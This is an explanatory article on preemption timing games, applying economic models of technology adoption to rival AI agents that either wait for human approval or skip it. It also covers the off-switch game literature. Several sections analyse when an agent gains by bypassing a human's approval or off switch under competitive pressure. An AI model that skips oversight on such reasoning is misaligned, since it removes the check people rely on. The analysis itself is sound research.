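# Preemption timing games when rival agents act without waiting for approval

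## What is a preemption game, and where does waiting for approval come in?

In game theory, a preemption game is one in which each player chooses when to act and, over some stretch of time, acting first is worth more than acting second. A player could gain more by waiting, but a rival may act first. Economists use these games to study when firms adopt a new technology or enter a market. AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf) face the same problem when some have to ask a human before acting and others do not.

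Suppose Anna and Ben both want the last ticket to a concert, and each sends an agent to buy it. Anna's agent has to get her approval of the finished checkout. Ben told his agent in the morning to take any seat under 80 dollars. If Anna is in a meeting when her agent asks for approval, Ben gets the ticket. Both arrangements exist in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by AI agents. In its "Human Present" mode, the user sees the final checkout and approves it. AP2 also has an "open" mandate, which records the user's limits and goals before any particular cart exists, so that the agent can complete the purchase by itself.

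Sellers can have the same problem. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI buyers favoured whichever proposal reached them first, which gave the fastest businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In many cases, buyers picked the second or third proposal only 0 to 7% of the time. A seller's agent that had to wait for a manager to approve its price would do badly in that market, even if the price was good.

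Anna's agent is a deferential agent, which means it does not act until a human has approved the action. Ben's agent is a rival that skips approval and acts as soon as doing so is worthwhile. The delay gives Anna a chance to notice if the concert is on the wrong date. Whether that chance is worth the risk of losing the ticket depends on how valuable her check is and on what Ben's agent does in the meantime.

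### Timing games

A timing game is a game in which the players' decision is when to act. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, describe the two-player version with three payoffs, each of which depends on the time t of the first action:

- The leader payoff, L(t), is what a player gets by being the only one to act first, at time t.
- The follower payoff, F(t), is what a player gets if the other acts first at time t and it then responds as well as it can.
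- The tie payoff, M(t), is what each player gets if both act at the same time t.

If Anna's agent plans to buy at time a and Ben's at time b, Anna gets L(a) if a is earlier, F(b) if b is earlier, and M(a) if the two times are the same. When payoffs depend on chance, the players compare their average payoffs. Riedel and Steg assume that F(t) is never below M(t). This is natural when the follower still has a move to make, because it could have acted at the same instant, so its best response cannot be worse than a tie. *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) extends the definition to any number of players by specifying payoffs for every group that might act first together. A player may also plan never to act.

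A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own plan. A subgame-perfect equilibrium remains a Nash equilibrium from every later moment onward, including moments that play would never reach if everyone followed the plans. This requirement excludes threats that a player would not carry out.

A small game that Laraki and colleagues take from the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole illustrates the definitions. A dollar lies between two players, who can grab it at fixed moments. A lone grabber gets 1 and the other player gets 0, but if both grab at once, both lose 1. Suppose the rival grabs with probability p at each moment. Grabbing then brings 1 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, or 1 − 2p on average. In the only equilibrium where both players behave alike, p is one half, and grabbing and holding back are both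 worth zero on average. There are also equilibria in which one player always grabs and the other never does.

### Preemption and attrition

Whether a slow player suffers depends on the kind of timing game. *Caller Number Five and related timing games* (Park and Smith, 2008) sorts the economic models into two classes. In one, the war of attrition, delay hurts the players and each prefers that the others act first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced this game in 1974 with the example of two animals fighting over a fallen prey. Fighting harms both animals, and the first to give up loses. "Acting" here means quitting, and F(t) is above L(t).

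In a preemption game, players benefit as time passes, but each wants to act first. Park and Smith illustrate this with a version of the dollar game in which the pot grows by one unit every period. Both players prefer a larger pot, but each would rather take it than let the other do so. The leader's payoff, L(t), rises over time and, for at least part of the game, exceeds the follower's payoff, F(t).

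Firms deciding when to buy a new machine face payoffs like these, as Hoppe (2002) explains in her survey *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*. Each firm has a reason to wait because the machine gets cheaper every year, but the first to install it takes business from its rival. If one firm plans to adopt at the best date for a leader, the other does better by adopting slightly earlier. The first firm then has a reason to move earlier still. In Fudenberg and Tirole's (1985) equilibrium, the first adoption therefore happens at the earliest time when leading is worth as much as following.

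A market can change from one class to the other. Hoppe describes a model in which nobody knows whether a new technology works until one firm tries it. The firms race if success is likely enough, but if it is unlikely enough, each does better to let the other go first and learn from the result. Near the threshold, a small fall in the probability of success can turn the race into a waiting game and leave both firms better off. A slow approval process can therefore make an agent miss the opportunity in a race, but in a waiting game it lets the agent see how the rival's attempt turned out.

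### The off-switch game

None of this explains why an agent would ask a human in the first place. The standard model of that decision comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human. The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, though its goal is to do as well as possible by the human. It has three options:

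1. It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U.
2. It can announce the action and wait, after which the human either lets it proceed, yielding U, or switches it off, yielding 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

A perfectly rational human lets the action proceed when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, so it is never worse than acting, which yields U, or switching off, which yields 0. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero.

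Let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3.

| | Action is good (0.7) | Action is bad (0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Wait for approval | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once yields 7 − 3 = 4. Waiting and acting only if the human approves yields 7, because it keeps the 7 from the good cases and avoids the loss of 3 from the bad ones. The value of approval is the difference between these two yields, before subtracting any loss from the delay, so here it is 3. The general formula also gives 3, because the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of its gain over switching off (7) and its gain over acting at once (3).

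The value of approval falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the action were good with probability 0.95, acting at once would yield 9 and waiting would yield 9.5, a gain of half a point. If the robot were certain, waiting would gain nothing.

The value of waiting also depends on the human's answer being tied to U. If a coin toss decided whether the action went ahead, waiting would be worth half of 4, which is worse than not asking. Real people judge better than a coin toss but not perfectly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for a human who decides correctly only with some probability. If that probability is q for good and bad actions alike, waiting in the example is worth 7q − 3(1 − q), or 10q − 3. With a human who is right 90% of the time, the value of waiting falls to 6 and the value of approval to 2. At 70%, waiting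 and acting are worth the same, and below that the robot does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

Under one common set of assumptions, the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| is no larger than σ²/2β. The robot therefore waits over a wider range of μ when it is less certain about U or the human is less erratic.

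Asking for approval can be worse than acting without it, even when the human is rational, if the agent has information that the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows which version of the operating system the code suits, and only the human knows which version is running. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it runs code for the older version immediately, which is harmless, and asks only about code for the newer version, which could crash the machine, the average payoff is 1.75.

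### What the off-switch game leaves out

In this model, an approved action is worth exactly as much as the same action taken at once, so delay doesn't reduce its value. Garber and colleagues state that their version keeps this assumption. Freedman and Gleave (2022) drop it in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*. The human needs time and effort to judge a proposal, the robot has to stand by meanwhile, and these losses add up over many decisions. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before picking up each mug. It would be safe but nearly useless, and a robot that took these losses into account would sometimes act without asking. In the numerical example, if asking reduces the payoff by c, waiting yields 7 − c, so the robot should ask as long as c is at most 3. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, similarly treat human attention as scarce and study when to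 use it.

A fixed penalty for asking still doesn't capture what happened to Anna. In the off-switch game nobody else can act, so the opportunity is still there when the human answers. Wängberg and colleagues mention that people are too slow to trade stocks in milliseconds, but they treat slowness as a cause of wrong answers, not as a chance for another trader to act first. With a rival, how much an agent loses by waiting depends on the rival's plans. An agent that waits an hour loses little if every competitor needs a day, but it may lose the whole opportunity if one of them needs only a second. Agrawal and colleagues note that almost all earlier work on the off-switch game concerns a single agent, and they show that agents that would each wait when alone may not wait when together.

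Waiting is valuable in both models. In the dollar game, the pot grows over time. For a deferential agent, the opportunity's value rises from 4 to 7 when the human's answer arrives. A rival that skips approval can take the opportunity while it is still worth only 4.

### Why there must be a conflict over who acts

A preemption game requires that leading be worth more than following, so the presence of a second agent is not enough. Suppose that two agents can order medicine for the same hospital, that one order is enough, and that either agent's order would serve equally well. One agent waits for a pharmacist's approval and the other does not. If the agent that doesn't wait orders first, the hospital's expected payoff is 4. The payoff would also be 4 if the deferential agent skipped approval to order first. L(t) therefore equals F(t), and the deferential agent has no reason to rush. The hospital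 does lose the 3 that the pharmacist's check was worth, but the deferential agent could not have prevented that loss by rushing, because it would have had to skip the check too.

Now suppose the agents work for two different hospitals that need the same last shipment. An agent that acts first without approval gets 4 for its own hospital, and one that comes second gets nothing. Each agent now has a reason to act before the pharmacist answers, even though the technology and the risk that the order is a mistake have not changed.

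Agents can be in conflict even when their interests are not opposed. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, all agents receive the same realized payoff but may hold different beliefs about it. If an agent expects its own action to be worth 4 and its rival's only 1, it expects to lose 3 by coming second, even though both are trying to help the same people. Separate sales targets for two agents of one company could have a similar effect, since each agent would count the other's sale as a loss.

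Where such a conflict exists, it raises two questions: how far competition shortens the wait for approval, and what an agent loses by unilateral deference (waiting for approval when its rivals do not).

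## How does the threat of being overtaken bring action forward?

How far competition shortens a wait depends on whether players can see and respond to each other's moves. Economists worked this out for firms deciding when to buy a new machine, starting with firms that fix their purchase dates in advance.

### Firms that fix their dates in advance

In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) studied two firms that weigh the falling price of a new technology against the profit from adopting it first. In Hoppe's account of the model, both firms choose their adoption dates at the start and cannot change them later. This is equivalent to assuming that neither firm ever learns what the other has done.

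In a made-up example of the model, two printing firms, Ash and Birch, each earn 10 a year with their old presses, and both look ten years ahead. If only one firm has the new press, it earns 16 a year and its rival earns 9. Once both have it, each earns 13. The press costs (8 − t)² in year t, so its price falls from 64 at the start to 9 in year 5 and 4 in year 6, and it is free from year 8.

The firm that adopts first raises its profit by 6 a year, from 10 to 16, so it should wait until year 5, when the price stops falling by more than 6 a year. The firm that adopts later raises its profit by only 4 a year, from 9 to 13, so it should wait until year 6. If Ash commits to year 5 and Birch to year 6, neither can gain by changing its own date. Ash ends up with 109 and Birch with 107.

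Ash and Birch are identical, yet they adopt at different times and one earns more. In *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) showed that this difference in timing is purely strategic, since it appears even when all firms are alike and know exactly what the innovation is worth.

When dates are fixed, a firm gains very little by narrowly overtaking its rival. If Birch commits to adopting in year 4.9, Ash still adopts in year 5, so Birch has the new press to itself for only about five weeks. Birch also pays a higher price for the press, and its total falls from 107 to 106.

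### Firms that can respond

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms watch each other and change their plans. Ash now sees Birch install the press in year 4.9 and postpones its own installation from year 5 to year 6, the best date for a follower. Birch therefore has the new press to itself for more than a year, and its total rises from 107 to almost 109. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, identifies this as the difference from Reinganum's model, in which firms do not postpone adoption when a rival adopts first, even though postponing would be better for them.

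The payoffs now depend only on when the first adoption happens, as in the definitions of L(t), F(t) and M(t).

| First adoption | Leader, L(t) | Follower, F(t) | Tie, M(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 100 | 104 | 88 |
| Year 3 | 105 | 105 | 96 |
| Year 4 | 108 | 106 | 102 |
| Year 5 | 109 | 107 | 106 |
| Year 6 | 108 | 108 | 108 |

Both firms would like to lead in year 5. That plan unravels as follows:

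1. Suppose Ash plans to adopt in year 5. If Birch lets it, Birch gets 107. If Birch adopts a moment earlier, it gets just under 109, so it adopts a moment earlier.
2. Ash can work this out. It would now be the follower, with just under 107, and it does better by moving its own date slightly ahead of Birch's.
3. The same comparison applies to any planned date t at which L(t) exceeds F(t). In year 4, for example, leading is worth 108 and following 106, so a firm that expects its rival to act in year 4 should act just before.
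4. In year 3, leading and following are both worth 105. A firm that expects its rival to act then gains nothing by acting sooner, because before year 3 it is better to follow than to lead.

Year 3 is the preemption time, T1, the earliest time when leading is worth as much as following. One firm adopts in year 3 and the other in year 6, and both earn 105. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization. The first adoption comes two years sooner than with fixed dates, and both firms earn less.

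Each time a firm moves its adoption date forward, it pays slightly more for the press but avoids a larger loss from coming second. Neither firm can stop this process by announcing that it will wait, because the other would then adopt first.

With two firms, this is the only outcome as long as leading at the best date is worth more than any joint adoption. That is true here because each firm gets at most 108.25 from adopting together. When a late joint adoption is worth more, it can also be an equilibrium. *A Reverse War of Attrition (2026)* still treats Fudenberg and Tirole's model as the standard account of preemption.

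Evidence that firms behave this way is mixed. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the surviving paper was less likely to adopt the presses than it would otherwise have been, as one would expect if the threat of a rival had been hurrying it. But Karshenas and Stoneman, who studied computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption affected its timing.

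### Why nobody waits past T1

The unravelling argument rules out later dates, but it doesn't explain why a firm would act at T1. The leader payoff is still rising in year 3, so if Ash could be sure of leading in year 4, it would wait and get 108 instead of 105. It acts in year 3 only if it believes Birch will otherwise act almost immediately.

Riedel and Steg point out that several well-known models of investment leave out the threat of being overtaken. In those models, the follower plans to enter at its own later date. If Birch planned to wait until year 6 whatever Ash did, Ash could safely wait until year 5. In Fudenberg and Tirole's equilibrium, Birch is also ready to adopt in year 3 and waits until year 6 only because Ash adopted first.

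Strategies that produce this behaviour are surprisingly hard to write down. Ash and Birch cannot both adopt at exactly T1, because each would get the tie payoff of 96. If Ash adopts at T1, Birch has to be ready to adopt "immediately after" T1, but in continuous time no moment comes immediately after another.

An obvious remedy is to let the firms choose their moments at random. Economists describe such a choice by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a firm acts now, given that it has not acted yet. Suppose Birch has hazard rate λ. If Ash waits for a short time dt, the leader payoff rises by L′(t)dt, where L′(t) is the slope of L. With probability λdt, Birch gets in first and Ash loses the difference between leading and following. The gain and the loss balance when

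λ = L′(t) / (L(t) − F(t)).

For the presses, λ is 1 per year in year 4, 2.4 in year 3.5, 13 in year 3.1 and 133 in year 3.01. At T1 the denominator is zero and the rate is infinite. Steg proves that the accumulated rate is infinite over any interval starting at T1, however short, so Birch would have to adopt at T1 with certainty. The same reasoning applies to Ash, so both would adopt at the same time.

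### The infinitely fine grid

Fudenberg and Tirole used the grab-the-dollar game, where L = 1, F = 0 and M = −1, to show what continuous time leaves out. When both players behave alike, each grabs with probability 1/2 per round. Each round then has four equally likely outcomes: one player grabs alone, the other grabs alone, both grab, or neither does. They play until someone grabs, so each player wins alone with probability 1/3, and they collide with probability 1/3. On average each gets (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0.

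None of this depends on how long a round lasts. As the rounds get shorter, the game ends almost at once. Laraki and colleagues explain that the only candidate description of this in ordinary continuous time is that both players grab at time zero. The players would then be certain to collide and the payoff would be −1, but the true payoff is 0. The description leaves out the sequence of rounds in which one player might grab while the other holds back.

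Fudenberg and Tirole's solution is to keep the rounds. At a given time t, the players can go through an infinite sequence of rounds that takes up no time, and in each round they act with some probability α. This is the "infinitely fine grid". Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, give a short derivation of α. Suppose the rival acts with probability α in every round:

- A player that never acts gets F, because the rival acts sooner or later.
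- A player that acts now gets M if the rival acts in the same round and L if it doesn't, or αM + (1 − α)L on average.

A player is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which requires

α = (L − F) / (L − M).

For the dollar, α is (1 − 0)/(1 + 1) = 1/2, as before. A given player ends up leading with probability (1 − α)/(2 − α), and the players collide with probability α/(2 − α).

| Year reached without adoption | Chance of acting per round, α | Chance that Ash leads | Chance that Birch leads | Chance of a collision |
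|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

At T1, each firm has a vanishingly small chance of acting in any one round, but there are infinitely many rounds, so one of them acts. The two firms almost never act in the same round, so each leads with probability 1/2.

The later rows show the threat of being overtaken. If both firms reached year 4 without adopting, at least one would adopt at once. Each would expect 0.4 × 108 + 0.4 × 106 + 0.2 × 102 = 106, which is exactly the follower payoff in year 4, because the risk of a collision cancels out the higher leader payoff. A firm that waits past T1 in the hope of leading later finds that its rival has already acted.

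### What happens with real dates

Firms do not make infinitely many decisions in an instant, so the grid is useful only if it approximates decisions at ordinary dates. Fudenberg and Tirole illustrated it with the dollar game but did not formally connect it to an adoption game played in rounds. Steg saw a reason for doubt, because play in the last round can determine play in all the earlier ones. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end, for instance, players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

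Steg settled the matter by allowing the firms to adopt only on a list of dates, such as the first of each month, and working backwards. Late in the game, following is no better than a tie and both firms adopt. At an earlier date, let V be what a firm expects if nobody acts now. If leading is worth no more than V, nobody acts. If it is worth more, each firm acts with probability

(L − V) / (L − V + F − M).

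This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the firms behave alike. Steg proved that as the gaps between dates shrink, V falls to F whenever leading is worth at least as much as following. Replacing V with F in the formula gives (L − F)/(L − M), which is Fudenberg and Tirole's α. The first adoption moves to T1, and each firm leads with probability 1/2.

The proof works backwards in time, with V dropping a little at each date on which the firms might act. If V stayed strictly between F and L, these drops would not shrink as the dates became more frequent, so their total would grow without limit. V is never below F, so it has to settle at F.

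Applying Steg's formula to Ash and Birch shows how the pressure builds up as the firms make decisions more often:

| Firms can adopt | Earliest date with any chance of adoption | Each firm expects |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Year 4 | 107.3 |
| Twice a year | Year 4 | 106.8 |
| Once a month | Year 3.25 | 105.7 |
| At any time (the limit) | Year 3 | 105 |

When firms can act only once a year, each adopts with probability 1/9 in year 4, 1/2 in year 5 and 1 in year 6. A firm that lets year 4 pass has a good chance of still being able to lead in year 5, so waiting is fairly safe. When firms can act every month, a firm that waits faces the same risk twelve times a year. The threat of being overtaken is therefore strongest between players that can react quickly, even if the value of the opportunity changes no faster.

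Steg's result covers only firms that behave alike. If the firms can distinguish their roles, they may take turns, so that Ash would adopt on one date and Birch on the next. The outcome then depends on the list of dates and on whose turn comes first. Theorists are still working on what it means to react instantly. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) builds a general theory of such reactions that addresses questions left open by Fudenberg and Tirole and by Riedel and Steg.

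### When the payoffs are uncertain

Ash and Birch know the price of the press years ahead. Riedel and Steg extended the equilibrium to payoffs that change randomly and that players observe over time. A plan is then a rule such as "enter once monthly profits reach a certain level".

In one of their examples, two firms can each pay a fixed cost to enter a market whose profits fluctuate. When profits are low, a firm does better to follow. Above a certain threshold it does better to lead, because the first firm has the market to itself until profits are high enough for two. The first firm enters when profits reach that threshold, and if profits start below it, each firm is equally likely to be first. The threshold corresponds to T1 in the case where payoffs are known in advance.

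In a variant of the dollar game, one player is American and the other is European, and the European has to change the dollar into euros at a fluctuating rate of X euros per dollar. If both grab at once, each pays one unit of their own currency. In equilibrium, the European grabs with probability 1/2 and the American with probability X/(1 + X). When the dollar is worth 0.8 euros, the American grabs with probability 0.44. The American's probability depends on the exchange rate because it has to leave the European indifferent between grabbing and holding back.

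Riedel and Steg proved that an equilibrium of this type exists if the leader payoff rises on average and neither the leader nor the follower payoff jumps. If the payoffs can jump, somebody may act before leading is worth more than following for both. They describe two firms that could switch to a new product. One already has good technology, and the other will catch up at a random time, after which both would want to switch first. For one choice of parameters, the advanced firm would get 2.5 if it alone switched at once, and the other would get 1 if it alone did. These payoffs add up to 3.5, but if both firms wait for the second to catch up, they can expect at most 3.35 between them. At least one would therefore do better by switching now, and in every equilibrium somebody switches before the second firm catches up.

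Steg and Thijssen found a similar effect without jumps, in a model of two coffee shops that can each switch to a different franchise. A shop may do better to switch while following is still worth more than leading, because if it waits and a race breaks out, it risks losing the advantage of leading. T1 reliably predicts when the first action happens if payoffs change smoothly and predictably, but uncertainty can make it happen even earlier.

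### Ten hours of checks

The same calculation applies to agents deciding how long to check an action. In another made-up example, two rival agents are considering the same purchase, and each can have people and software check it first. Without checks, acting is worth −2 on average. As the checks accumulate, the value of acting rises in a straight line to 5 at hour 10 and then stays flat. An agent that comes second gets 1, perhaps from a less attractive alternative, and if both act at the same time, each gets −1.

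An agent with no rival would wait the full ten hours and get a payoff of 5. With a rival, the agent that acts first, at hour t, gets −2 + 0.7t, and the follower gets 1. These payoffs are equal when t = 3/0.7, or about 4.3. One of the agents acts at that hour, with less than half of the checks complete, and both have an expected payoff of 1.

| Follower payoff, F | First action | Each agent expects |
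|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hour 2.9 | 0 |
| 1 | Hour 4.3 | 1 |
| 3 | Hour 7.1 | 3 |

Competition shortens the wait before agents act, down to a minimum set by the follower payoff, which is what an agent gets for coming second. The minimum wait is long when coming second is nearly as good as leading after a full check, and short when coming second is nearly as bad as acting without any checks. An agent that would still do well in second place has little reason to hurry, and its rival, knowing this, has less reason to hurry too.

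The tie payoff does not affect the floor. If each agent lost 10 instead of 1 in a collision, the agents would act less often in each round, but T1 would still be hour 4.3. Faster checks do not help the agents. If the value of acting rose from −2 to 5 in five hours instead of ten, somebody would act after 2.1 hours, with the same share of the checks complete and the same expected payoff of 1.

The agents would gain nothing even if both waited until hour 10. The formula for α gives (5 − 1)/(5 + 1) = 2/3, so they would collide half the time and each would lead a quarter of the time. Each would expect 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as at hour 4.3. To gain from the completed checks, they would also need a way to decide which of them acts.

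In some cases, preemption can bring action forward all the way to time zero. For the two hospitals competing for the last shipment of medicine, ordering first without approval is worth 4 from the start, and coming second is worth nothing. Leading is therefore better than following from the start, so T1 is zero and at least one agent orders at once. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games (2026)* proves a related result for a game in which two players decide, round by round, whether to liquidate. If the gain from liquidating now is large enough relative to the gain from liquidating in the next round, and the gains eventually shrink, both players liquidate in the first round in every equilibrium.

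## How much value does the race destroy, and where does it go?

In the ten-hour example, leading after a full check is worth 4 more than following. This difference is the rent. In equilibrium, one agent acts at hour 4.3, when leading is worth no more than following, so none of the rent is left.

The leader loses 4 by skipping the last 5.7 hours of checks, each of which would have added 0.7 to the value of acting. None of this goes to the follower, which gets 1 either way. Economists call such a loss rent dissipation. The loss is larger when coming second is worse. The race would destroy 2 if the follower got 3, and 5 if the follower got nothing.

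### Early action, collisions and spending on speed

Besides acting too early, rivals can dissipate a rent by acting at the same time and colliding, or by spending money to be faster.

The later the hour both agents reach without acting, the less they lose from missing checks but the more they lose from collisions. The table compares their expected combined payoff with the total of 6 they would share if one acted at hour 10 and the other followed.

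| Hour reached | Loss from missing checks | Chance of a collision | Loss from collisions | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 32% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 2 |

At hour 10, for example, a collision leaves the agents with −1 each, or −2 together, instead of 6. This loss of 8 happens half the time. The two kinds of loss add up to 4 at every hour in the table.

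Suppose the seller opens only at hour 10 and handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. The agents can finish their checks and cannot collide, but the one with the faster connection gets 4 more than the other. Each agent secretly decides how much to spend on speed, and the bigger spender always wins. If one agent were sure to spend 2, the other would spend slightly more, so in equilibrium each picks a random amount between 0 and 4, with every amount equally likely. An agent that spends 3 wins three times out of four, which is worth 3 on average, so it only breaks even. Together the agents spend 4 on average, and each again expects 1.

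The sellers of fast connections receive this money, so it is not lost the way the value of a skipped check is. But it pays for work and equipment whose only use is to get one agent ahead of the other.

### When does the whole rent disappear?

Richard Posner's *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1975) argues that firms will spend money to obtain a monopolist's profit. Economists had usually treated that profit as a transfer from customers to the firm. If ten firms have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth 1 million dollars, each is willing to spend 100,000 dollars on trying. The winner profits, but the ten firms together spend the entire million.

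This conclusion assumes that firms compete on equal terms and that their spending has no useful by-products. The second assumption is often wrong. When Ash installs its press two years early, its customers may get better printing two years sooner, and so gain part of what the firms lose. A purchase that an agent makes with half its checks missing has no such benefit.

*Understanding Rent Dissipation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1987) analyzes the problem with game theory, where the amount of rent lost depends on what the rivals can do and observe. Unequal costs are enough to save some of the rent. If one of the two agents could buy speed at half price, it could guarantee a win by spending 2 to match the highest speed the other would ever buy. In equilibrium, it keeps 2 of the rent on average, and the two agents together spend an average of 2 instead of 4.

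A small head start can save almost all of it. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied two firms that do research towards the same patent. The longer a firm has worked, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any moment. One firm alone would make a profit, but if both worked until the discovery, both would expect a loss. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other drops out at once, for the following reasons:

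1. As the firms gain experience, each approaches a point at which it would pay to continue even if the other never gave up.
2. The firm that started earlier gets there first. Its rival would still expect a loss at that moment, so the rival would quit.
3. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter has no reason to spend anything.

The late starter quits even though it might have made the discovery first by luck. It competes only if it can overtake the leader in experience or progress. For example, if the research needs a preliminary invention, the late starter may find it first, so both firms may spend heavily until one of them does. The same can happen if firms learn about each other's work only after a delay, because the late starter can catch up before the leader responds. When Fudenberg and colleagues shortened this delay to zero, the late starter again quit at the outset. Fast observation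 therefore reduces waste in the patent race, but it is also what lets Ash and Birch preempt each other.

The economist David Mills found another exception in 1988. Birch can threaten to buy a press before Ash does, and it spends nothing until it buys. But if a firm has to invest in several steps, it must pay for the early ones to make its threat believable. Mills showed that one firm can then earn almost as much as a monopolist.

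### More than two players

With two firms, preemption equalizes their payoffs. Fudenberg and Tirole found that this result does not generally extend to markets with three or more. It does hold for any number of firms in the simpler case where a firm's profit before it invests doesn't depend on how many rivals have already invested. Even then, the timing of investment can be quite different from that in the two-firm race.

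Suppose three firms can enter a new market that will close in year 10. Entering in year t costs (8 − t)², the same as the press. A firm earns nothing until it enters. It then earns 4 a year while there are two firms in the market and 2 a year once there are three. If two firms try to enter at the same moment, a draw decides which goes first, and the other can then reconsider. The entry dates follow by working backwards:

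- The last firm has nobody left to race. It enters in year 7, when the cost stops falling by more than 2 a year, and its payoff is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.
- The second firm to enter earns 4 a year until year 7 and 2 a year afterwards. Entering second is worth 5 in year 5, so the race for second place ends there.
- The date of the first entry depends on what a firm earns while it is alone. At 8 a year, entering first is worth 5 in year 3, so somebody enters then. At 5 a year, the extra income before year 5 doesn't cover the higher cost of entry. Nobody enters before year 5, and then two firms enter together.

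| A lone firm earns | Entry dates with preemption | Total payoff | Entry dates fixed in advance | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a year | Years 5, 5 and 7 | 15 | Years 5.5, 6 and 7 | 17.25 |
| 8 a year | Years 3, 5 and 7 | 15 | Years 4, 6 and 7 | 21 |

Each firm ends up with 5 in both cases. Raising the reward for being alone adds nearly 4 to the total when dates are fixed, but nothing when firms can preempt each other.

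Each firm is content to enter in year 5 even though the other does too, so their joint entry is not a collision. Being first is hardly worth racing for, because the race for second place is so intense that the first firm would have very little time alone. Economists have proved that such clusters occur whenever one more competitor reduces profits only slightly, and that they can include more than two firms. Preemption can lead several firms to adopt a technology at about the same time without any learning, although researchers have often concluded from this pattern that firms learn from each other.

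Payoffs can become unequal if entering first is attractive from the start. If a lone firm earned 12 a year, entering at time zero would be worth 10, and no rival could enter earlier to compete that advantage away. The winner of the draw would get 10 and the others 5. Without a draw, the firms would collide or look for ways to be faster. Traders face a similar situation when a price changes, because they all want to react first but can't react before the change.

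### The race for speed in financial markets

High-frequency trading firms use computers that buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Suppose one firm offers to sell shares in a fund at $100.00, and news in another market makes the shares worth $100.05. Until the firm cancels its offer, anyone who accepts it makes 5 cents per share. Other firms race to accept the outdated offer while the first firm races to cancel it.

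Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used exchange data precise to the millisecond to compare futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices normally move together, but within a single millisecond they are almost unrelated, so a trader who sees one move can profit by trading the other. According to the Richmond Fed, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The profit per opportunity stayed the same over those years.

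The profit did not shrink, because it depends on how far one price moves before the other catches up. A faster trader closes the gap sooner, but the gap is just as large when it opens. The race between agents that check their actions stops at hour 4.3 because each hour of checking they skip makes the action less valuable. The trading race has no such stopping point. A trader who reacts in 7 milliseconds instead of 97 gives up none of the profit, so firms gain as much from the next improvement in speed as they did from the last.

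*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm has to pay for speed to avoid losing to the others. Even if all firms were equally fast, someone would win each race, because exchanges process orders one at a time. In the model of Budish and colleagues, investors ultimately pay for the race, because firms that post offers expect to lose sometimes and so charge a wider spread between their buying and selling prices.

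Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured the races directly. Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they don't show who lost a race. A British regulator obtained all messages, including those failed attempts, between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. There were about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

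A typical stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one per minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed their order. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these stocks. The average race was worth about 2 pounds, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later.

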